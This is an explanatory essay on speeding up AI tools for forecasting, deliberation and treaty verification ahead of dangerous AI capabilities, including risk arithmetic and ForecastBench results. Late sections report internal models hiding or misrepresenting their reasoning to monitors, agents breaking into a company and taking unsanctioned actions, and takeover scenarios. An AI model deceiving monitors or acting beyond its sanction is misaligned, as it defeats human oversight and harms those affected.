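# Speeding up AI tools for forecasting, deliberation and coordination ahead of dangerous AI capabilities

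## The proposal and where it came from

AI companies are working towards systems that can carry out AI research on their own, and their models may also help people design weapons. Either could create dangers faster than governments can respond. Since 2024 a small group of researchers has argued that AI can also supply some of the protection, provided the protective tools are in use before the dangerous capabilities arrive. They want to speed up the uses of AI that help people foresee events, settle what is true and reach agreements, without changing the underlying models.

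Qureshi (2025), in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that even a small speed-up could matter, using a case like this one. Two governments would each agree not to train a certain kind of AI system if each could check on the other, but neither will let in human inspectors, who would see commercial and military secrets. An AI monitoring tool that examined the records in confidence and reported only violations might make a treaty possible. The governments could sign it in time if the tool worked a few months before anyone could build the dangerous system, but if the tool came a few months after, the system might already exist.

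### Three kinds of tool

Epistemic tools help people work out what is true or likely. Fact-checkers belong here, and so do forecasters. One design in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) is a forecaster that works like a search engine: the user types in a question about the future and gets back a probability as good as a superforecaster's, meaning a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI.)

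Deliberation tools help a group reason together, find where it agrees and state a shared position. Forethought's example is "fast facilitation", software that quickly identifies a group's main points of agreement and disagreement so that its members can reach a decision they can all accept.

Coordination tools help parties with different interests find, make and monitor agreements. In automated negotiation, an AI system bargains for each side, and a neutral system that both sides trust searches their confidential information for a deal. The treaty monitor is also a coordination tool.

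Proponents group these tools differently. Qureshi has two groups, epistemic and coordination. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, add a group of "risk-targeted" applications, such as software that automates research on AI safety or screens orders for synthetic DNA. Qureshi leaves those out because each deals with one threat and does not improve decisions in general. Neither scheme has a separate group for deliberation. Help with moral reflection counts as epistemic, and Forethought's later designs put facilitation under coordination. Deliberation still deserves separate treatment, because people who share a question need different help from people who are bargaining against each other.

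### The parent idea

The general strategy goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom argued that somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and that no ban can be fully effective in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single release of a self-replicating machine into the natural environment could end humanity. Governments and funders can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons.

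Bostrom treated AI as a single item on his list of technologies. He thought superintelligence was worth having early despite its dangers, because it could advise on policy and help against threats such as nanotechnology. He also saw a strong case for information technology and surveillance, which could make people collectively smarter and rules easier to enforce. The newer proponents apply his reasoning within AI, asking which uses of it should come first.

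Between the two came an attempt to make the idea usable for policy. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, posted their version in October 2022 and revised it in December 2023. The journal *Science and Public Policy* published it in 2024 under a new name, "risk-sensitive innovation". They recommend delaying or halting technologies that raise risk and advancing three kinds that lower it. Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, explains the three in a chapter of his own, *Differential Technology Development*:

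- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture does this to a fossil-fuel power plant, and permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, have done it since the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the basic technology as it was. His example is car safety: seat belts, crumple zones, airbags.
- Substitute technologies give the same benefit with less danger, as clean energy does in place of fossil fuels.

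Sandbrink and colleagues attach two conditions. People must be able to foresee what a technology will do and to change its timing. The paper makes the modest claim that both are sometimes possible.

AI tools for better decisions fit this scheme unevenly. Sandberg counts trustworthy methods of verifying compliance among the safety technologies, so the treaty monitor has a clear place. A forecasting tool fits less clearly, because it lowers risk only if somebody reads the forecast, believes it and acts differently. Sandberg thinks the strategy works best where the protective technology has a direct causal link to the danger, and worst where its effects are several steps removed or the technology is general-purpose. By that standard, forecasting and deliberation tools are among the harder cases. Bostrom's reason for favouring them anyway would be that something that makes people wiser helps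 against many threats at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

The proposal is closely related to def/acc, or defensive acceleration, which *Beyond Defensive Technology* credits to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Supporters of def/acc want to speed up technologies that protect society broadly. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes the newer proposal as def/acc narrowed to AI, with an emphasis on threats to humanity's survival.

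The appendices also describe the alternatives. Bostrom's strategy applied to AI is called "differential AI development", and it has several branches. One is speeding up chosen uses of AI, called "differential application development". Another is slowing down the AI work that raises risk, which Forethought wants in the portfolio but considers less promising and less neglected. A third, "differential paradigm development", is favouring safer ways of building AI. For example, a developer might build an agent by putting scaffolding (software that provides steps, search and other tools) around a language model instead of training the whole agent end to end, because the scaffolded version is easier to inspect.

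Changing how developers build AI could have longer-lasting effects than any single tool, since later systems build on earlier ones. But it is expensive, because the dominant methods tend to have rich backers, and it is more likely to speed up AI in general. Forethought admits that the border with applications is blurry, since one generation's application can become the next generation's way of building AI.

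### How the proposal developed

Lukas Finnveden published the first text in the sequence, *Project ideas*, in January 2024 and thanked the researcher Carl Shulman for many of the ideas. Nobody knows whether AI will be able to help analyse hard questions about treaties, digital minds or cheap destructive weapons before or after it gains the capabilities that cause these problems. This uncertainty weakens the natural case for leaving such questions until AI can help answer them, so Finnveden wanted to "differentially accelerate" the analytical help.

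Finnveden also distinguished making a model more capable from getting better at drawing out and using what it can already do, a distinction later writers use less than they might. He much preferred the second kind of work, because he thinks the risk of AI seizing control comes largely from a model's unused and poorly understood abilities.

In May 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, presented the idea as a business in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, which says that Shulman was the first to suggest it. A company could start with ordinary customers, perhaps in finance, to gain money and credibility. It would also do things a purely commercial founder might not, such as giving political leaders a free version. They would then already be using the tool for other things when a huge decision about AI came up at short notice. Todd's proposal shifted some of the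 attention from inventing tools to making sure decision-makers have them in time.

Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024) gives a more careful account of which uses of AI to speed up relative to others. It distinguishes "understanding" (forecasting, policy, strategy, philosophy) from "building" (coding, AI research, biotechnology, robots). Building usually gives clearer feedback and is easier to model precisely with mathematics, while understanding draws on messy evidence from many fields and is hampered by political bias. If the two call for different methods, a funder can speed up one more than the other. Finnveden only suspects that favouring understanding is good, and he acknowledges exceptions to each of these contrasts.

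He cares about this because he expects most AI catastrophes to come from "unforced errors", in which powerful people who do not want AI to take over underestimate the chance that it will. He wrote that his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if they had well-calibrated beliefs. That estimate is one person's judgement, with no model or data behind it, but it shows how heavily the argument depends on better beliefs. He also warned about the bitter lesson, the observation that general methods using more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise, so the next model may make a clever forecasting system pointless. He therefore favoured durable projects, and demonstrations that would get AI companies and governments to invest.

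Earlier discussion was mainly about tools for improving knowledge. In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt extended it to negotiation, verification and tools against particular threats. They also described practical ways to speed up a tool's development and adoption, from collecting training data to persuading institutions to use it, and said that people worried about existential risk should treat this as a major area of work.

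Qureshi brought the proposal to a wider readership in September 2025, in a more measured tone. She calls the field immature, warns that some projects will achieve nothing and a few may do harm, and advises picking tools that the market neglects and that are hard to misuse.

Two publications from 2026 made the idea more concrete. Forethought's design sketches, whose overview appeared in February, replaced broad categories with named products in five clusters: public debate, personal decisions, strategic awareness, coordination, and privacy with assurance. In April, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, also from Forethought, considered what happens when AI does most of the work of developing the tools. They argue that the main obstacle around 2024 was weak models, but by 2026 it was that nobody had put in the effort to build the many useful tools that were now possible.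 Next, they expect computing power, users' trust, and ground truth (independent facts against which to score an AI's answers) to be scarce. They name two resulting dangers: epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers people away from the truth without their noticing, and trust lock-in, in which people keep trusting an undeserving tool because it won their trust early.

The agreement between these texts should not count for much as independent support, because they develop one line of thinking among people who read and thank one another. The first three draw on Shulman's suggestions, Finnveden wrote or co-wrote three of the texts, and Qureshi acknowledges drawing extensively on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt.

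### Speeding up versus slowing down

Forethought has two reasons for putting effort into speeding up helpful AI tools rather than slowing down dangerous AI. First, fewer people object. Many developers are earnestly trying to advance powerful technology, and delay has real downsides, so a campaign to slow them down creates opponents, while almost everyone can support a better fact-checker. Second, one actor can do it alone. A group that wants a negotiation tool can start building it, but if one company gives up a profitable line of research, another may take it up.

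Sandberg puts the second point in terms of the "unilateralist's curse". When many well-meaning actors judge a project separately, and any one of them can carry it out, a harmful project will probably go ahead because somebody misjudges it. The same effect helps good projects, since only one actor has to see their value. Suppose ten funders decide independently and each has a 20% chance of backing a useful tool. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the tool is harmful and each funder has a 20% chance of failing to notice, the chance that at least one backs it is also about 89%, so freedom to act alone is an advantage only where people can tell good tools from bad ones.

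Slowing down a technology sometimes works, at least partly. Sandberg reviewed many attempts to control technologies and found that none worked completely, but some did much better than others. American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy and move. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has held up fairly well, and there has been little interest in the weapons since. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. Frontier AI needs large facilities, but it also has some of the strongest commercial incentives of any technology, so the historical record does not settle whether slowing it down would work.

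The political side of the argument has weakened since 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and senior scientists at Google and OpenAI. In October 2026, Forethought published Avi Parrack's argument that the United States could pace its frontier AI without giving up its real edge over China, which is having about nine times the computing power. The statement asks only for the means to slow down, but slowing down now has supporters inside the companies that Forethought expected to resist it.

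Qureshi replies that people can both slow AI development and speed up these tools. The two do help each other, since a deal to slow down needs monitoring, which is a coordination tool. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* suggests a further link, that AI advisers that reasoned well might recognise runaway AI progress as too dangerous and help people bring about a pause.

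A harder objection is that speeding up a tool achieves little if the danger speeds up with it. Suppose a dangerous capability is due in month 24 and a protective tool will be in use by month 30, leaving people exposed for six months. Bringing the tool forward by four months cuts that to two. If the same work also brings the danger forward by four months, the exposed period is six months again. Bostrom recognised this in 2002, when he called advances that help attack and defence equally "neutral" for security.

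How likely that is depends on the tool. Forethought considers negotiation software peripheral to AI progress. Such software might speed progress up by adding to the hype and drawing in investment, or slow it down by taking talented people away from other AI work, but either effect should be very small. Automated research could have a larger effect, because methods for one field may carry over to AI research. There Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool early against the lost preparation time. Qureshi worries about forecasting too, since a system that predicts well may also plan well. She still expects any effect on overall AI progress to be tiny compared with that of the billions already going into general AI, though neither she nor Forethought offers a measurement.

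Delaying the dangerous capability by four months would shorten the exposed period as much as getting the tool four months sooner, and it would also give every other safeguard more time. But the tools run on the same general models as other AI applications, so a blanket halt to frontier AI could delay a treaty-monitoring tool as well as the AI development it is meant to monitor.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a limited monopoly for an international project in Forethought's January 2026 working note, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. The monopoly would cover only very large training runs aimed at AI that can automate AI research or produce something potentially catastrophic, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train other large models, and governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage AI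 for forecasting, ethical deliberation and deal-making. He thinks inspectors would need to watch only a handful of companies because such training runs are so expensive. The plan depends on separating permitted from prohibited abilities, and MacAskill concedes that this may be too difficult, because an outsider might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with some further training.

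## How an earlier tool could lower risk

A forecasting or negotiation tool lowers risk only if it works, the right people use it, it changes one of their decisions, and the new decision reduces the danger. For the treaty monitor, the software must catch violations reliably, two governments must both accept it, they must sign a treaty they would otherwise have refused, and the treaty must prevent a training run.

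A tool lowers risk only if several steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of working well enough, the right people then have a 50% chance of using it, it has a 25% chance of changing their decision, and the new decision removes half of the danger. On average the tool removes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 of the danger, which is 5%. These figures are invented, but none is especially pessimistic. Software that screens DNA orders depends on fewer steps, because nobody has to change their mind once a supplier installs it.

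Information sometimes changes what an AI company does. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Early in September the company said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief executive said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety, so it had already committed to a response before the finding. The finding came from OpenAI's assessment of its own model, not from a forecasting tool, so the episode supports only the later steps in the chain. In a 186-page report published in mid-August, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models needed no pause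 if it followed the report's safeguards.

### Unforced errors

The case for epistemic tools depends heavily on Finnveden's premise that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors" and his estimate that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve that risk. In his Forethought article, he makes the same argument about human extinction. He writes that almost nobody with power wants it, and he strongly suspects that the rest could stop the few who do.

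His estimate is a personal judgement. It assumes that the people who matter are wrong about the risk now, that they would act once they saw it correctly, and that they could still prevent the takeover at that point. It also applies to a world in which beliefs are already well calibrated, which no single tool could bring about. If the chance of takeover is 10%, halving it lowers it by five percentage points. A tool that took people a tenth of the way to calibrated beliefs might lower it by half a point, if the benefit grows in proportion.

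It is also hard to know what a calibrated belief would be. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, draws on a tournament in which 170 superforecasters and subject specialists debated threats to humanity, typically for dozens of hours each. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts still imply an annual extinction risk from new biological dangers about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. An AI forecast could match either group's view, and the other group would have no quick way to check whether the forecast was right.

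The premise does not depend on any single estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Forethought restated it in 2026 with more emphasis on speed, arguing that better tools would help decision-makers keep up as events move faster and become more complicated. Leaders can make avoidable mistakes because they believe something false or because they work out the truth only after they had to decide.

### What a few months are worth

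Some simple arithmetic shows when an earlier tool helps. Take a danger that continues month after month once it has begun. Let *h* be the chance of catastrophe in each month, *e* the fraction of that chance that the tool removes, and *s* the number of months by which somebody brings the tool forward. If all of those months fall inside the exposed period (the time between the danger's arrival and the tool's effective use), then

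risk avoided ≈ *h* × *e* × *s*.

As an illustration, if the danger is 0.5% a month and a tool that removes 20% of it arrives 3 months earlier, the risk avoided is 0.005 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. The 20% has to account for every step between having a working tool and reducing the danger. If it is 5%, as in the earlier example, the risk avoided drops to 0.075 percentage points.

Extra months with the tool do not lower risk if they fall outside the exposed period. The table varies only the date when the tool would have come into use without the speed-up, while the danger, the tool and the 3-month speed-up stay the same.

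| Danger begins | Tool in use without a push | Tool in use with a push | Months of exposure removed | Risk avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | Month 30 | Month 27 | 3 | 0.3 points |
| Month 24 | Month 25 | Month 22 | 1 | 0.1 points |
| Month 24 | Month 20 | Month 17 | 0 | None |

In the last row, the tool would have been ready before the danger anyway, so a funder who sped it up would have added convenience without lowering the risk. The tools worth speeding up are therefore those that would otherwise arrive after the danger, and these may not be the most valuable ones.

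The tool's advantage does not have to last. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought, point out that scaffolding can be worth building even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete, if the boost comes during a critical period. Under the formula, the tool in the first row still removes three months of exposure if it becomes obsolete in month 31.

With other dangers, a tool has to arrive before a certain point to be much use. A tool for monitoring a treaty, for example, is little use once a country has built the system the treaty would have banned. Sandberg gives the example of quantum-safe encryption, which the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to put in place before quantum computers can break nearly all current codes.

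Suppose that without a push the tool would miss its deadline by 0 to 24 months, with every delay in that range equally likely. A 3-month speed-up would make it arrive in time only if it would otherwise have been up to 3 months late, which has a 3/24, or 12.5%, chance. If there was also an even chance that the tool would have been on time anyway, the chance that the speed-up makes the difference halves to 6.25%.

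The 12.5% is only the chance that the monitor arrives in time. If a monitor that arrives in time has a one in ten chance of leading to a treaty, and the treaty lowers the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points, the speed-up lowers that probability by 0.125 × 0.1 × 5, or about 0.06 percentage points. Whether that reduction justifies the effort depends on the cost and on how many months the effort can gain.

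### Why fast progress makes a month worth more

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company delegating a growing share of AI development to its own AI systems, which speeds up the work. According to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic finds that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a tool built on a three-month-old model can handle tasks about 60% as long as the newest model can. If the doubling took a year, the figure would be 84%, so the same delay leaves a tool further behind when progress is faster.

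Whether it also reduces safety more depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of hazard. "State" hazard comes from having a dangerous model in the world, and it builds up for as long as the model is there. "Step" hazard comes from creating a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long that takes.

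A tool might need models two doublings more capable than the ones that create the danger. If capability doubles every year, people are exposed for 24 months before the tool arrives, and a 3-month speed-up cuts that exposure by an eighth. If capability doubles every four months, they are exposed for 8 months, and the same speed-up cuts the exposure by three eighths. If the danger is all step hazard, the speed-up avoids about three times as much risk under the faster doubling. If it is all state hazard, the speed-up avoids about the same amount of risk in both cases.

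Gan's main scenario has equal amounts of each and runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and treats them as judgements rather than estimates. Surveys of AI researchers report much lower medians of 5 to 10%.

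How the hazard is spread over time matters more here than its overall level. It is tiny at first and then climbs steeply, so three quarters of it falls in the last three months. Gan does not include a protective tool, but the hazard curve is enough to calculate the effect of one that removes 20% of the hazard from the day it comes into use. If the tool arrives in month 15 instead of month 18, when the period ends, the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to about 69%. If it arrives at the start instead of in month 3, the probability drops by only about 0.1 percentage points. The simple formula uses an average hazard per month, so it would not show this difference.

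Tools that lower risk by helping people agree to a pause can't safely wait for the last few months, because a pause has to come earlier. Gan calculates how an extra month's pause affects risk if safety research continues at its usual share of computing power. The research makes every later model safer, but the current model remains dangerous in the meantime. At the start of the scenario, the benefit far outweighs this danger. The advantage shrinks steadily, and from about month 16 a pause raises the risk, because the existing model is already dangerous and little future danger remains for the research to reduce. A treaty monitor that arrived then would be too late to lower risk by helping governments agree to a pause.

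A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for AI research moved into safety research, cuts Gan's risk estimate from 75% to 15%. Starting the pause later can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive. If that productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, Gan's best starting date moves to about month 9. Even then, the tools that help bring about the pause are needed well before the danger peaks.

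### Whether the tool and the danger arrive together

Much of this assumes that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. He argues that many technologies develop slowly and independently, so their order is largely an accident. AI tools and AI dangers do not develop this way. A model that can analyse a treaty in depth may also be able to plan a cyberattack, and both abilities may appear on the same day, when a company finishes training it.

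The mathematician John von Neumann made a general form of this objection in a 1955 essay that Clancy discusses. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought efforts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps five years, and that a division into useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten. Clancy replies that a few years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. The proposal needs only a temporary lead, whereas von Neumann was thinking about permanent control of technology.

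When the same model makes both the tool and the danger possible, preparation can still affect which comes first. Neither can arrive before the model does, but the tool also needs things like data, an interface and users who trust it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want people to prepare these in advance, so that the tool comes into use as soon as a model can support it. If the model makes an attack possible in the same week, this preparation cuts the time people are exposed from months to days.

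If a dangerous capability needs a weaker model than the tool does, people will be exposed at least until the stronger model exists, however well they have prepared. This may be the usual order, because AI gets clearer feedback to learn from in coding, which speeds up AI research, than in strategic judgement. That difference is a reason to expect the helpful abilities late, but also to think that deliberate work on them could make a difference. Finnveden can imagine AI companies working continuously on forecasting and strategic analysis, or using their models almost entirely for technical research, though he admits that being able to imagine both may only reflect his own ignorance.

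A company can also control who gets to use a model's abilities first. OpenAI planned to give trusted testers access to Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities before releasing them to the general public. The model's offensive and defensive abilities existed at the same time, but defenders could start using them first. This works only while the company controls access and no rival releases an equally capable model without such limits. It also doesn't reduce the risk that the model itself misbehaves inside the company.

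### Dangers that are already here

It may be too late to have the tool ready before some dangers arrive. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources in November 2026. They said Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that are difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. They also said many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The accounts are anonymous, but some incidents are public. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. It also lists 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models that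 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded during cyber testing.

If the danger continues, its early arrival is a reason to speed up the tool. People are exposed until the tool is in use, so each month saved means one less month of exposure. Sandbrink and colleagues likewise found that changing the timing of technologies can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful one. Missing a deadline removes only the benefit that depended on meeting it.

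However, protection may be harder to achieve later. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should limit the growth of a technology that nobody can scale back. In one version of their model, a harmful technology can become harmless as people develop safeguards, but this may happen more slowly the larger the technology has grown. Slower growth then gives people time to develop the safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume this link between size and difficulty rather than demonstrate it, but it seems plausible for AI that many businesses already depend on.

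The strongest models are inside AI companies, but governments and charities have to build their tools on public ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was already using "Model 2" heavily for coding and other internal work in August and had no plans to release it. A forecasting tool built on the best public model could therefore be well behind the systems whose risks it is meant to assess. Finnveden foresaw this in 2024 and recommended starting some forecasting projects inside AI companies, or at least in close contact with them.

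### When people know and carry on

Finnveden's premise also does not easily account for people who understand the danger and go ahead anyway. Fortune (2026), covering a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, quotes someone as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The same person says that the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* similarly describes the companies publishing warnings, then releasing bigger models and preparing to sell shares. If this is right, a better forecast would add little to what the leaders of these companies already believe.

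Besides ignorance, Finnveden worries about races in which each side thinks that, compared with winning, losing would be about half as bad as an AI takeover. He expects a government that saw a significant chance of takeover to stop a race among its own companies. He is less sure about races between countries, but he is fairly optimistic that they would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the chance at 20% or more. On this view, a company's leaders, their rivals and the governments above them all have to be worried, and each has to know that the others are. A forecaster they all trusted might bring that about.

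Coordination tools avoid much of this difficulty because they don't require anyone to change what they want. In a passage quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic complains that without a global coordination mechanism, companies and governments must make hard safety decisions under competitive pressure. A company in that position may already prefer a slower race and lack only a way to be sure that its competitors will slow down, which a treaty monitor would provide. The objection is therefore much stronger against forecasting than against verification.

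Getting epistemic tools early could also help them gain support, whenever dangerous AI capabilities arrive. Finnveden thinks people will more readily support a new way of finding the truth while they still expect it to confirm their beliefs, and may oppose it once they learn that it contradicts them. A government that already used a forecasting system for ordinary economic questions might find it awkward to drop the system over an unwelcome forecast about AI. If the system first appeared with that forecast, the government could decline to use it. This still relies on people caring about accuracy. A commenter on *AI for Epistemics* suspects that most of the task is getting more people to try to understand things accurately more of the time, and a better tool may do little about that.

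### AI advisers as a reason to slow down

Some proponents hope that AI advisers would counsel against a runaway race. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai (2026) suggests that strategically competent AIs could recognise that they are not good enough at alignment or philosophy for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. They could then persuade or help humans to pause. People who trust AI at roughly the human level but fear what comes next could work towards this outcome.

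AIs might have their own reasons for caution. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI that cannot ensure its successor will share its goals has reason to avoid building one, much as humans do. He disputes the usual argument that any AI that could improve itself would do so because greater capability helps with almost every goal.

An AI adviser helps only if it is wise enough to see the danger before other systems are capable enough to cause it, but AI currently learns coding and mathematics more easily than long-term strategy. People must also have good grounds for trusting the adviser. A company that profits from faster AI has an incentive to train away an adviser's doubts about AI development, and an adviser that aims to please will tell an ambitious chief executive to go ahead. If cautious advice persuades only some competitors, the others gain ground.

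Wei Dai adds that making AI better at strategy could backfire if the AIs are not aligned, because they would be better at pursuing their own ends. This worry is more than theoretical, since Mills' sources inside the companies say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. If such a model advised slowing down or speeding up, the advice might be sincere or might serve some other purpose. A commenter on Wei Dai's post is unsure which path is less risky, but expects AI to get better at strategy regardless, because companies are already improving their models in that direction.

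## Forecasting tools and how accurate they are

An AI's forecasts are easier to judge than its strategic advice, because the predicted event eventually happens or doesn't. Several groups now score AI forecasters against skilled people. The best systems do about as well as superforecasters on short-term, well-defined questions, but many of the questions that matter for AI risk are longer-term and less well defined.

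### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters are general models with scaffolding that guides their research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tried one on a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. "Will the project succeed?" is too vague to score, so he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Even that is ambiguous, since "rate" could mean the number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year.

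The system, from the company FutureSearch, started three subagents, which are extra runs of a model that each research part of the question. Within two minutes it had read 16 websites. After five minutes, and at a cost of $8, it estimated the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources.

A forecaster often starts from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Here the record was poor, since fifty years of work on cold vaccines had failed and even the COVID lockdowns reduced the main cold viruses only modestly and temporarily. The system then considered the project's own obstacles. Its products were at least five years away and would need regulators' approval, and many people would not bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness. The probability stayed low because the project needed all of these steps to go well.

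The model also needs current news because its training data end at a certain date. Metaculus (2026), an online forecasting platform that runs contests for AI forecasters ("bots"), cites a test in which removing a system's search tool made its error score 3.6 times as bad.

Bots then make several separate estimates. Metaculus' standard bot runs the same prompt five times and combines the answers. Before giving a number, the model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen. Other developers combine models from different companies because their models tend to make different mistakes. In Metaculus' survey of its autumn 2025 contest, prize-winning bots called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the other bots.

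Alexander asked a rival system, Preseen, for a second estimate, and it gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. The average of the two AI estimates is 7.9%.

The last step is calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 8 in 100 of the events it rates at 8% happen. A developer can compare a bot's old forecasts with what happened and correct any regular error. The usual correction, Platt scaling, turns a forecast *p* into a new one, *p′*:

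ln(*p′* / (1 − *p′*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The developer picks the *a* and *b* that would have given the best scores on past questions. If *a* is 0, setting *b* above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, which helps when a bot's forecasts have been too close to 50%. With *b* at 1.2, for example, 7.9% becomes 5.0%. The company Cassi AI skips this step because it finds current models already broadly well calibrated, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

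The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the rate of colds has not halved by 2040, the 7.9% forecast scores 0.079², or about 0.006. If it has halved, the forecast scores 0.921², or about 0.85. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A single result shows little, because a good forecaster's 8% forecasts should still score badly about one time in twelve, so testers average over many questions. Platt scaling improved the bots' average Brier score on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

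### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularised the term "superforecaster". Every ForecastBench question is about something that has not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answer in training.

Each round has 250 "dataset" questions, which software generates from regularly updated statistics, such as whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other 250 are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. The two halves count equally. Because entrants answer different questions at different times, the institute adjusts each Brier score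 for how hard the questions were.

In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than the best AI models. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25, so the superforecasters' score was 68% below that baseline and the model's was 60% below. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

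AI systems seem to have tied with superforecasters a few months before the central estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if a system and the superforecasters were equally good. The result was 41% for Cassi AI's system, 15% and 16% for two from xAI, and 14% for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5% before they call a difference real.

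A test that finds no difference between AI systems and superforecasters may have too few questions to detect a modest gap, so it does not prove that they are equally accurate. The institute says only that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Cassi's system did score above the superforecasters on market questions, the first system to do so.

By the autumn the gap between superforecasters and AI systems had almost closed. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised systems, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Ordinary people average 62.8, and all three scores are closer to 50 than to 100.

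### Objections to the comparison

The human forecasts in ForecastBench are old. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update. It says its forecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and that teams have consistently beaten individuals in experiments. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasting and so has a financial interest in the comparison.

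The Forecasting Research Institute had already admitted that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was gathering more human forecasts. New forecasts will fix that problem, but the comparison will still be flawed unless the superforecasters can work as a team, and Good Judgment doubts that the design will change to allow this.

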